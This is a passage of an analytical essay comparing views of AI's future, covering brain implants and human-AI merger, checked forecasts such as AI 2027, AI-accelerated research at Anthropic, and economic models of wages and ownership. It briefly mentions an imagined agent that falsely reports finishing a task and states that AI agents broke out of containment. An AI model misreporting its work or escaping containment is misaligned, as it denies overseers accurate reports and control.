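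Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded, has raised $252 million (Chowdhry, *Merge Labs*, 2026). It aims to connect with neurons through molecules instead of electrodes and to use ultrasound (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The appeal of this approach is that it could reach more of the brain than electrodes do. Aleph, another ultrasound company, estimates in *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) that a thousand electrodes capture at most 0.001 per cent of the brain.

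### Why a faster link may not make a faster thinker

For a paralysed person, the main limit is the link between brain and machine, and improving it can transform their life. Musk's claim is about healthy people, who can already type and speak. Zheng and Meister think these people are limited mainly by how fast they can think.

Their best evidence comes from blindfolded speedcubing, in which a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. Studying the cube hardly uses the fingers. In one record attempt, it took about 5.5 seconds. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so the competitor took in about 65 bits, or roughly 12 per second. He acted on the information at about the same rate, which would be a strange coincidence if slow hands were the limit.

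Zheng and Meister's estimate of ten bits per second is rough. Their table includes 39 for speech in an international comparison and 28 to 45 for reading, partly because researchers measure information in different ways. But the eye's light-sensitive cells can send more than a billion bits per second, so even 50 would be tiny by comparison. The brain already receives far more than it can use, so sending it more is unlikely to speed up thinking.

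Zheng and Meister call the contrary belief "the Musk illusion". A person could have any of about a thousand thoughts in the next second, so it feels as if they are all waiting to get out, but they come one at a time. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, so he might as well use a telephone.

Amdahl's law leads to the same conclusion. If someone spends 50 minutes working out what to write and 10 minutes typing it, a perfect implant would save at most 10 minutes of the hour.

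*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) explains why engineers can keep improving implants without speeding up the people who use them. An implant might record an enormous number of signals, and software can turn some of those into recognisable brain states, such as preparing to say a word. The user then has to select and confirm the ones they want to express. More electrodes help most with recording and recognition, so confirmation increasingly limits the user's speed.

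Jiang also doesn't expect implants to install skills like software. A pianist's skill depends on the size of her hands, the control of her muscles and years of correcting errors, so another person couldn't use a copy of her brain activity. Jiang leaves open whether an implant could write facts directly into memory.

Jiang acknowledges a weak point in the argument, which is that researchers have measured human speed only through natural bodies and ordinary tasks. People might have a faster stream of plans or ideas that never reaches the hands or mouth, and only better implants would reveal it. Researchers have not found such a stream so far.

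Matt Angle, who runs Paradromics, defends fast brain implants on other grounds in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*. He imagines a game in which a player throws a basketball into the left hoop when a screen shows a cat and the right hoop when it shows a dog. Choosing the hoop takes only one bit of information, but seeing the picture and making the shot involve far more, and are what make the game fun. People who have lost their sight or movement may want that experience back, and a spoken description won't replace it. He adds that an implant may need to record a lot of data to extract a small amount of information, just as a speed camera needs a sharp picture to read a short licence plate.

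These are good reasons to build fast implants, but they don't support Musk's argument. Angle sells high-data-rate implants and would benefit from saying they speed up thought, yet he largely accepts that human decisions are slow. AI doesn't have that limit, and Zheng and Meister expect machines to operate at thousands of bits per second on roads redesigned for them. They advise people to stay out of the way.

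### Would the person or the machine decide?

Speeding up thought would require more thinking capacity. In *Bandwidth Is Not the Bottleneck*, mdserruya argues that "a bonobo with a perfect Neuralink remains a bonobo", because apes and humans have similar senses and hands but differently organised brains. mdserruya instead proposes growing a parallel system alongside the brain. Kurzweil's external neocortex would also add thinking capacity, not just a faster link, so the bandwidth argument doesn't refute him.

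Anyone who wants merger to keep people in charge faces a problem. If the original brain has to confirm each important decision, the merged person is still slow, but if it doesn't, the machine part makes decisions without it. The choice between a slow human check and a fast machine remains, but it is now inside one head, where outsiders would find it harder to see which part was deciding.

Today's implants already raise a mild form of this problem. The BrainGate typing system passes its output through a language model that predicts what the user probably meant. OpenAI expects future interfaces to rely on AI that can "interpret intent" from "limited and noisy signals" (*Investing in Merge Labs*, 2026). The noisier the signal, the more the result depends on the AI's guess. Harrell rated 92 per cent of his sentences as accurate or mostly correct, and he can see the rest on a screen and correct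 them. Someone whose implant supplied a judgement instead of a sentence might have nothing to compare it with.

Angle warns that patients lose agency, the sense of being the one who acts, when an AI copilot takes over most of their movements. A defender of merger could reply that people never control most of what their brains do. A person turning a key doesn't choose how each muscle moves. Jiang describes much of human behaviour as a few slow decisions on top of a layer of fast, automatic control. An AI could be another fast layer that serves goals the person sets.

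That might well work for moving a robotic arm. It is less convincing for deciding what to believe or whom to trust, where the fast layer could shape the person's goals as well as carry them out. A company could also change that layer overnight with a software update, unlike a person's own reflexes, which developed with the rest of the body. A merged person would therefore need the AI to be aligned as much as anyone who uses a separate AI, and would be less likely to notice if alignment failed.

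### Would it still be the same person?

The philosopher Susan Schneider raises a different objection in *Artificial You* (2019). Kurzweil thinks of a person as a pattern of information, which could in principle survive a move from brain cells to a computer. Schneider points out that a pattern can have copies. Suppose a scanner records someone's brain without damaging it, and the recording is then run on a computer. The original person is still there, so the upload must be someone else. Destroying the brain during the scan would kill the original person without making the upload any more like them.

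Kurzweil's answer is gradual replacement. The body constantly replaces its material, and if artificial parts took over from neurons a few at a time, there would be no moment at which one person stopped and another began. This avoids the problem of the person left in the chair, but many small changes can still add up to a large one, just as losing one hair at a time eventually leaves a man bald.

Schneider also thinks we don't know whether artificial parts could support consciousness. If they couldn't, someone might go on talking and working as before while experiencing less and less. Patternists, her name for people who share Kurzweil's view, also have to explain how much enhancement a person can survive, since enhancement changes the pattern. The philosopher Derek Parfit would have been less troubled, since he argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that what matters is for a person's memories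 and character to continue, even if the result isn't strictly the same person.

If Schneider is right, uploading would put successors in charge of the world instead of people. Among Tegmark's futures, this would be closest to "Descendants", which Conn summarizes as AIs replacing people who regard them as worthy heirs. Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* similarly objects that even Altman's good outcome would mean the extinction of our species. That claim is too strong if some people have implants and everyone else carries on as before, but it is fair if everyone uploads.

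The computer scientist Stuart Russell objects to the whole idea of merging for safety. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he remarks that if people need brain surgery just to survive their own technology, they have probably made a mistake somewhere. Advocates reply that the mistake may be too hard to undo. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* argues that strict limits would require unprecedented surveillance and coercion, and that people may need a faster fusion with machines to keep their grasp on the world. This would be a serious reply if surgery provided the promised safety, but on the evidence about human speed, it would not.

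### Equality, mental privacy and the hardware in a person's head

The effect of a merger on inequality depends on how well the implants work. If they give healthy people little that a phone doesn't, the rich will gain little by buying them, and the main injustice will be that some patients can't afford one. If implants add as much as Kurzweil predicts, the gap between people with and without them could be larger than any that money creates today. People who objected to surgery might feel they had no choice once their colleagues had it, whatever happened to their wages. Much would also depend on the rules a society adopted. Among the merged societies Tegmark imagines, "Libertarian Utopia" relies on property rights, while "Egalitarian Utopia" abolishes property and guarantees everyone an income.

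Mental privacy is a problem even for implants that don't increase intelligence. Jiang compares a high-bandwidth implant to a "side-channel probe", a way of learning a system's secrets from signals it leaks. The implant could pick up tiredness, an emotion, or a word that the user considered and rejected. Harrell, a volunteer in a clinical trial, used his implant for 3,800 hours, producing what his researchers believe is by far the largest recording of one person's brain at the level of single neurons. An employer or insurer might have other uses for such a record, and rules written for messages and medical files may not cover it.

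An implant's owner also depends on the company that supports it. Electrodes can stop working, and Musk put the share still working in Arbaugh's implant at 10 to 15 per cent. Software can make up for some of the loss, but only while someone maintains it. Zheng and Meister report that patients given implants to restore their sight all remained legally blind, that the main companies went out of business, and that the patients still have the abandoned hardware in their eyes.

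## Whose predictions have held up so far?

Kurzweil's dates for merger are still ahead, so nobody can check them yet. The tool and transformative camps have made predictions that people can check now, some of them jointly. In July 2025 Kapoor, Thomas Larsen of the *AI 2027* team and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini attended a two-day workshop, where they looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. The joint Asterisk essay that followed in November lists what both camps expected.

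A prediction that both camps made doesn't favor either one if it comes true. It is more informative if it fails, because the failure shows whether events moved faster or slower than both expected.

### Benchmarks and errands

Both camps thought that by 2027 or 2028 a single AI system might do at least as well as human experts on all the standard tests of 2025, without special tuning for each. They thought this could include even ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people could solve every environment in the test when it launched in March 2026, while leading models scored under 1 per cent.

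By November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100 per cent in a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). In the standard set-up it scored 70.3 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent, according to his *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). The gap of about thirty points between Astra's two scores suggests that the software around a model still matters a great deal.

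AI improved just as quickly on other tests. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checks his own forecasts and other people's. In August 2025 he guessed that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI scored 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared how well several curves predicted data they had not been fitted to, and found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures.

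The shared prediction is therefore on track or ahead of schedule, but it doesn't help anyone choose between the framings. Narayanan and Kapoor think these tests are poor measures of whether AI can do a job. The *AI 2027* team also sees a gap between test scores and usefulness, but thinks it is smaller and takes tests of AI research skills more seriously.

Both camps also said they wouldn't be very surprised if AI in 2029 still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. They imagined an agent that gets lost on the page, books nothing and then falsely reports that it has finished. Average scores are a poor guide to this problem, because people still have to check an agent that succeeds 98 times in 100 and fails absurdly twice.

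The nearest broad measure is the Remote Labor Index, which tests agents on real freelance projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports a score of 41.3 per cent for the company's best model, so most attempts still fell short of a professional's work. But freelance projects are harder than errands, so this is weak evidence about whether agents can book flights. The prediction is also so cautious that almost nothing could refute it before 2029. The camps disagree more about when such failures will end. The *AI 2027* team said probably within ten years, and Narayanan and Kapoor said much later.

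### The proofs of autumn 2026

The two camps also expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to make scientific discoveries on its own. Work in mathematics has cast doubt on this prediction. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI, Claude, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers.

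Cutts (2026) reports in *AI is turning math into a science* that Alpöge published a four-page summary and held back a 250,000-page AI-written draft, which he considered "slop". The proof itself is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. No person has read it through, McBurnett (2026) points out in *After the heroes*, but the Lean community certified it within a day.

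Almost nobody expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis so soon. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median forecast for AI solving a problem of this class was about 2054. His own estimate was a 7 per cent chance by the end of 2027. In September 2026, an AI had already solved another of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Yudkowsky as saying that a week before the announcement, forecasters still expected the proof in 2035.

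Whether the shared prediction has failed depends on what "independently" means. Alpöge worked with Claude, although he wrote that it "far outpaced me near the finish line". VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) notes that people still set the agenda, supply the initial strategies and have to make sense of the results. The prediction still holds if "independently" means choosing the question and finding the way to the answer alone, but it has failed in mathematics, more than two years early, if doing most of the discovering is enough. A reader in 2025 would probably have understood the word in something closer to the second, looser sense.

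The proofs are fairly easy to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that the need to test things on people and organisations limits the speed of science, because a proof doesn't require such tests. But Narayanan and Kapoor also thought that few important tasks were like chess, where computation lets a machine far surpass people. Mathematical research now looks much more like chess than it did when they wrote that.

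The mathematician Kevin Buzzard said of the proof that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Terence Tao, another mathematician, wants the profession to give less credit for being first to prove something and more for explaining and simplifying proofs. That would leave mathematicians plenty to do, as the tool framing predicts, but they would spend more time trying to understand what the machine had done and less time directing it.

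More alarmingly, Yudkowsky argues that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at anything people can test definitively, including making better AI. Only part of AI research fits that description. Researchers can quickly check whether a new training method raises a score, but not whether it has made a model honest.

### How much AI research does AI do?

If Yudkowsky is right, the effect should appear first inside AI companies. In the Asterisk essay, both camps expected automating part of AI research to speed it up, "but not dramatically so", because another step would become the bottleneck. They expected dramatic acceleration only from strong AGI.

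Between August and October 2026, METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The earlier period ran from March 2024 to October 2025, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the speed-up, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current speed-up to help from AI.

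The estimate is rough. The speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR doesn't accept payment from AI companies for this work. This makes METR's judgement more credible but doesn't replace the missing evidence.

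Anthropic defines "dramatically accelerated progress" as AI capabilities improving twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research, plausibly because AI now does some of that research. The company told prospective investors in November that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks it already has (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

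By that definition the shared prediction has probably failed, since nobody in either camp thinks strong AGI has arrived. But the margin is small, and if the true figure is 1.4, the speedup in AI research has been about as undramatic as both camps expected.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's research and development in August, under human supervision, up from under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind this estimate, so the direction of change is more trustworthy than the exact figure. Leading a quarter of the work also need not make research a quarter faster, because the remaining work still limits the overall pace (Amdahl's law).

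A better test of the transformative argument is whether AI has research taste, the judgement that OpenBrain's automated programmers still lack in March 2027. In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn gave Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed the experiments, a fixed coding agent ran them, and the model drew the conclusions. Jaffe and Sherburn found that, compared with the best attempt on each task among 24 human experts, the model used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently. This efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

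On these tasks, models showed scientific taste earlier than they do in the scenario. But the researchers chose the eight problems, and part of a good scientist's taste is knowing which problem to work on. A model could plan experiments very well and still spend a year on an unimportant question.

Estimates of how much AI speeds up individual programmers vary far more. In its August 2026 forecast, the AI Futures Project cites a METR experiment that found programmers only 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast with AI. METR thought this was too low because developers who relied on AI, probably the ones it helps most, were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees, asked in April, estimated that AI made them about 4 times as fast on average, though they probably overrate the tools they build. Kokotajlo settled on 2 times.

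### How accurate has *AI 2027* been?

The AI Futures Project has graded its own scenario several times. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026, it found progress running at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. By August it put the figure at 70 to 90 per cent, depending on which measures it counted and how it combined them. Revenue, however, was higher than predicted. Todd notes that the scenario gives the leading AI company $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning at a rate of about $65 billion.

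Using METR's two estimates, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI is speeding up progress to about 1.7 times what it would otherwise be. This fits a doubling of which AI accounts for 80 per cent, since two to the power of 0.8 is about 1.74. They consider this five months ahead of *AI 2027*. The result surprised them, because three months earlier even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up that large by November.

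The team has moved its dates a good deal in both directions. After publishing the scenario, its members pushed their median dates for strong AGI back by two to four years. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his date for an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November all the forecasters said that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

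The forecasters deserve credit for publishing these changes. But a predicted date that moves by years within twelve months can't be relied on much, and the biggest reason for the latest change was a report whose best evidence is secret.

The scenario has done worse on politics. In its version of mid-2026, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and makes an enormous effort to acquire computing power. The AI Futures Project thinks it would probably have heard if this had happened. The group calls its forecast of public concern about AI its biggest error, although it suspects that the survey it chose was a poor measure. The scenario also gave OpenBrain better security than Anthropic and OpenAI turned out to have. It was more accurate about China's technical lag, which it put at about six months and the team later measured at seven.

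In 2021, Kokotajlo forecast the years up to 2026. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor call his technical predictions "eerily accurate", but they say that his predictions about society mostly pointed in the wrong direction and that he has conceded this. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* grades a different forecast from the transformative camp and marks as wrong the claim that secret algorithms would give America a lasting lead.

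The transformed economy later in the *AI 2027* scenario depends on governments waiving their own rules, the kind of prediction this camp most often gets wrong.

### Adoption, forecasting and persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor underestimated agents, but society has absorbed AI gradually, as they predicted. By the measure Todd uses, AI assisted with only 5.7 per cent of work tasks by the end of 2025, though that was more than the 4 per cent most forecasters had expected. He also finds no large effect yet on economic output or employment.

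Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July. That is extraordinary for such a young product, but less than you would expect if AI could do most of what its test scores suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor would put the difference down to how long it takes to build products and change organisations.

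"AI as Normal Technology" predicts slow adoption but doesn't say how slow. Adoption rates of 4, 6 or 12 per cent would all fit, which makes the prediction hard to refute. The AI Futures Project's claim about early adopters is narrower, and it has held for AI companies at least. Each side has been right so far about the organisations it chose to examine.

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams using simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They reasoned that forecasting requires good data and training but little calculation, so a trained team can already be nearly as accurate as possible.

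Only strong evidence would refute either prediction. A program that beat amateur forecasters wouldn't refute the first, and a chatbot that changed people's minds about a tax wouldn't refute the second. Comparing AI with a human team is also harder if the team may use AI, as Narayanan and Kapoor's view of human ability suggests it should be allowed to.

Some indirect evidence counts against their reasoning. Todd found that superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than AI experts did, so trained forecasters can be much less accurate than is possible. But he studied forecasts about technology, not geopolitics, and didn't show that an AI would have done better. On persuasion, Narayanan and Kapoor observed in 2025 that AI had not manipulated elections as many people had feared. That doesn't settle much either, because it may be that nobody capable of doing so had tried.

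### The record, and what would change each side's mind

| Prediction | Made by | Position in December 2026 | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI may saturate 2025's benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 | Both | On course or early | Neither |
| AI may still fail at simple errands in 2029 | Both | Not yet due | Neither |
| AI won't discover new science independently by early 2029 | Both | Failed in mathematics on a loose reading | Transformative, slightly |
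| AI is normal before strong AGI, but not after | Both | First half holds for most of the economy; second half untested | Neither |
| Research won't accelerate dramatically before strong AGI | Both | Probably failed at Anthropic | Transformative |
| AI spreads slowly through society | Tool | Holds, except in AI companies | Tool |
| AI won't clearly beat trained people at forecasting or persuasion | Tool | Open | Neither |
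| *AI 2027*'s technical pace | Transformative | 70 to 90 per cent in August; AI's effect on research ahead by November | Transformative |
| *AI 2027*'s account of Chinese policy in mid-2026 | Transformative | Apparently wrong | Tool, slightly |

The second half of the fourth prediction is nearly true by definition, because few would call the result normal if a machine did virtually everything better and more cheaply than the best people.

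Each camp can reconcile most of what has happened with its predictions. AI-generated proofs and faster research don't contradict Narayanan and Kapoor's view unless people deploy the results widely, and *AI 2027* is compatible with hospitals being slow to adopt AI.

Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, criticises this sort of flexibility. He writes that twenty years ago, even sceptical computer scientists would have agreed that the time to panic was when AI solved Millennium problems and AI agents broke out of containment. Both have happened, and he accuses the sceptics of choosing a new test each time AI passes the old one. The charge doesn't quite fit Narayanan and Kapoor, who said in advance that a breakthrough shouldn't change anyone's view of their thesis. But they also call the core of that thesis "almost tautological", and events can't give much support to a claim that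 is almost true by definition.

They nevertheless agree that their view will have failed or stopped being useful if anyone develops and deploys strong AGI by about 2035. They also say that if they are wrong, they will probably be "wrong wholesale". To get earlier warning, they planned to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents, into a way of detecting when agents become capable enough to transform a particular field. If agents became that capable in accounting, for example, and accountancy firms reorganised around them within a year or two, the claim that institutions slow everything down would be much harder to defend.

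The *AI 2027* team hasn't named a single decisive observation. It thinks strong AGI will more likely than not arrive within a decade, so its absence in 2035 would count against the team's view without refuting it. Kokotajlo usually compares events with a detailed scenario and adjusts his dates to match. His colleague Brendan Halstead has suggested that the trend could slow sooner if AI's honesty and judgement improve less quickly than its technical skill, which would limit its usefulness in research. If METR repeated its assessment in late 2027 and found that AI still sped up progress by a factor of only 1.7, the team's present forecasts would be very hard to defend.

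## What happens to jobs, wages and ownership under each framing?

AI has had no large effect on total employment so far, so most claims about what it will do to people's incomes rest on economic models. Growiec and colleagues follow the debate's framings most closely. They ask who would receive the income if AI is a tool, if it can do some essential tasks alone, and if it is transformative. They leave open how many people would be unemployed, since some might work for whatever wage they could get.

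### How the model divides income

Because output needs both machines and the thinking that directs them, the income goes to three groups: the owners of the machines, the owners of the AI software, and the workers. In symbols,

Y = [αK^θ + (1 − α)S^θ]^(1/θ)

S = [βH^ω + (1 − β)A^ω]^(1/ω)

where Y is output, K is physical capital, and S combines human and AI thinking as before, with ω below zero in the tool case and above zero in the transformative one. The weight α lies between 0 and 1, and θ is always below zero, because machines and thinking need each other.

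Growiec and colleagues assume that each group's pay roughly follows what it adds to output. People's share of the pay for thinking is then

βH^ω / [βH^ω + (1 − β)A^ω].

In the earlier example, β is one half and AI grows from 1 unit to 100 while human thinking stays at 1 unit. If ω is −1, S reaches only 1.98, but people's share of the pay for thinking rises from 50 to 99 per cent. This is because the extra AI is worth little without more human thinking, much as a hundred left shoes are worth little to someone with one right shoe. If ω is 0.5, S rises to 30.25 and people's share falls to 9 per cent.

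In the tool case, inequality rises at first because few people own AI companies. It then falls back towards its old level as AI's share of income shrinks towards zero. If AI remained a tool, the outcome would therefore be good for workers and disappointing for investors in AI software.

Partial automation leads to the same outcome more slowly. Workers move into the tasks that machines can't do, where they are scarce and earn high wages. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, in which work that is hard to speed up becomes more expensive as everything else gets cheaper. During this transition, people who do essential tasks that are hard to automate will probably earn much more, while those whose whole job AI can do will earn no more than the AI costs.

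### Why the owners of machines come out ahead

Once AI can do all the thinking, computers and robots are the scarce input to production instead of people. Growiec and colleagues conclude that capital's share of income will rise towards 100 per cent, while the shares going to workers and AI software fall towards zero.

The table illustrates this with made-up numbers, setting α at one half, θ at −1, and human thinking at one unit throughout.

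| | Start | Tool (ω = −1) | Transformative (ω = 0.5) | Transformative, with 30 times the machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Machines | 1 | 1 | 1 | 30.25 |
| Output | 1 | 1.33 | 1.94 | 30.25 |
| Share to owners of machines | 50% | 66% | 97% | 50% |
| Share to owners of AI | 25% | 0.3% | 3% | 45% |
| Share to workers | 25% | 33% | 0.3% | 5% |
| Workers' total pay | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.006 | 1.38 |

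If AI improves a hundredfold and nobody builds more machines, workers lose almost everything. If the stock of machines grows in step with AI, workers get a much smaller share of a far larger output, and their pay rises to more than five times what it was. A falling labour share (the part of national income paid for work) therefore doesn't always mean falling wages. The review *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI* likewise concludes that full automation would lower the labour share but that wages could go either way. Much depends on how closely AI can substitute for workers. If it were a perfect substitute (ω = 1) and machines kept pace, workers' pay would stay at 0.25 while output rose fiftyfold.

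In the last column, the owners of AI software get almost as much as machine owners, which casts some doubt on the claim that machine owners get nearly everything. Capital's share approaches 100 per cent only if AI keeps outgrowing the hardware it runs on. Yet Growiec and colleagues also assume that capital and thinking grow at the same rate in the long run, and if the two rates matched exactly, capital's share would stay the same. It is safer to conclude that workers' share shrinks towards nothing than to say how hardware and software owners would divide the rest.

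Either way, inequality would rise, because the ability to think is shared much more equally than anything else people own. Everyone has "exactly one brain", as Growiec and colleagues put it, and nobody can inherit another. On the Gini scale, where 0 means everyone has the same and 1 means one person has everything, they cite US figures of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and more than 0.9 for ownership of shares in public companies. As income moves from work to capital, its distribution comes to resemble that of wealth.

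These are all limits that the economy approaches as AI grows without end, and the model doesn't show how long that takes. The tool case and partial automation have the same end point in the model, although one might involve a few uneven years and the other decades of high inequality. AI companies could also take a very large share of income for a while before hardware becomes the bottleneck. Growiec and colleagues left out the details of markets and saving so that their results would hold under many different assumptions, but as a result a 45-year-old accountant can learn very little from them about the rest of her career.

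### Wages on the way to full automation

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model all work as tiny tasks, ranked by how much computing a machine needs to do each one. As computing gets cheaper, machines can do more of the list. If the list has no end, some work always remains for people. If it does end, which is plausible because a human brain can do only so much computation, machines can eventually do every task and wages collapse.

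Wages can also collapse well before that. Workers whose tasks machines have taken over crowd into the remaining tasks until there are more than enough people to do them, and any extra worker has to compete with a machine. In the model, this happens when machines can do a fraction K/(K + L) of all tasks, where K is capital and L is labour. Korinek and Suh's simulations start with 4.6 units of capital to one of labour, which puts the threshold at 82 per cent, and with machines able to do 61 per cent of tasks. If nobody built new machines, wages would fall by nearly two thirds by the time automation reached the threshold, even though 18 per cent of tasks would still need a person.

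But people do build machines, and more machines make the remaining human work more valuable. Korinek and Suh describe this as a race between automation, which eventually pushes wages down, and capital accumulation, which pushes them up. They simulated four versions of this race.

| Scenario | Pace of automation | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year | Rise indefinitely |
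| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | A large share of tasks quickly, the rest slowly | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

The bout of automation matters most for the model of Growiec and colleagues. The automation is partial, and it ends as they expect, with workers scarce and well paid. But people would first spend several years doing work worth little more than a machine's.

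Korinek and Suh's results depend on what else is scarce. When they add a fixed resource such as minerals, which earns a tenth of income, wages peak after about 10 years even under business as usual, and labour stops being scarce after 25. On the other hand, a society might keep some jobs for people, such as those of judges and priests, even when machines could do them. Enough of these "nostalgic jobs", as Korinek and Suh call them, could keep wages growing after full automation becomes technically possible.

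In their basic model, all workers are alike and can change tasks instantly. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, drop both assumptions for the years to 2030. They separate cognitive occupations, such as management, sales and office work, from all others, and assume that displaced workers must search for new jobs. The task shares and unemployment rates in the table come from *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (Axios, 2026).

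| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks that use AI | 4% | 12% | Nearly a third |
| Output, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |
| Wages in cognitive jobs, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wages in other jobs, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment | Little change | 4.6% | Nearly 12% |

In the extreme scenario, labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45 per cent. Output is about a third higher than it would have been without AI, so workers as a group earn roughly the same as they would have without it, and almost all the extra income goes to owners of capital. Electricians gain a great deal and accountants lose.

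That reversal depends on robots not improving quickly. Korinek and colleagues assume they won't, which is largely why their scenarios stop at 2030. They attach no probabilities to the scenarios, but they surveyed 10,980 American adults about how capable and widespread AI would become, and the median answers produced a result close to the substantial scenario. The paper comes from The Anthropic Institute, so an AI company's own researchers are describing how disruptive its products might be.

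### If people could buy more human thinking

None of these economists models merger, but changing one assumption would extend the model of Growiec and colleagues to cover it. In the extended model, people can buy more H, through an implant or some other device, instead of having one brain each.

Suppose human thinking is scarce and well paid, and ten people each supply one unit of it. If one of them buys a device that raises her supply to ten units, she provides 10 of the 19 units and receives about 53 per cent of the pay for human thinking, up from 10 per cent. The labour share in official statistics would still look healthy, because her income is paid as a salary. But much of that income is a return on the device, and if she rented it instead, its maker could take that part. The rich could accumulate human thinking as they accumulate shares and houses.

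Output could also grow much faster than in an ordinary tool future, because people could buy devices to get past the human bottleneck. As before, the nine without devices could gain or lose, depending on whether machines kept pace with all the new thinking. If machines did keep pace, the nine's unaided work might hold its value, but otherwise it would become cheap.

Merger does much less for workers if ω is above zero. At ω = 1, an extra unit of thinking in someone's head adds no more to output than the same amount of AI running on a computer, which requires no surgery. The device therefore benefits workers most when they are already scarce and well paid, and least when they most need help to compete. The extension also assumes that a device can add to H at all. Zheng and Meister's work on the speed of human thought gives little reason to expect that from a faster link alone.

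### Is AI replacing people or complementing them?

No one can measure ω directly, but some evidence bears on it. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced its test in October 2025, when the best agent matched a professional on only 2.5 per cent of the freelance projects. Anthropic's figure of 41.3 per cent came thirteen months later. The agents work without a professional's help, so each success is a project on which AI could replace a professional.

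This is strong evidence that AI can substitute for people on whole pieces of work, but weaker evidence about whole jobs, because people may keep the kinds of projects that agents fail at and charge more for them. The index also measures only what agents can do, not how many clients have hired one.

Anthropic's records of how people use Claude come closer to actual work. The company counts a conversation as automation if the user hands over a task with little further input, and as augmentation if the user and Claude work on it together. Anthropic reports that augmentation made up 52 per cent of conversations on its chat website in November 2025, and automation 45 per cent. PPC Land gives 53 per cent for augmentation in February 2026. Businesses that build Claude into their own software delegate more. In September 2025, Anthropic put automation at 77 per cent of that use. Anthropic's March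 2026 Economic Index reports that this share then fell sharply, though PPC Land attributes the fall to a change in how workflows are classified.

The figures for chat are steady, but users are moving towards delegation elsewhere. In the June edition of the index, Anthropic (2026) compares chat and its Cowork product with Claude Code, which is built for agents. Someone writing a blog post typically goes back and forth with the AI 13 times in chat or Cowork, but writes only one prompt in Claude Code.

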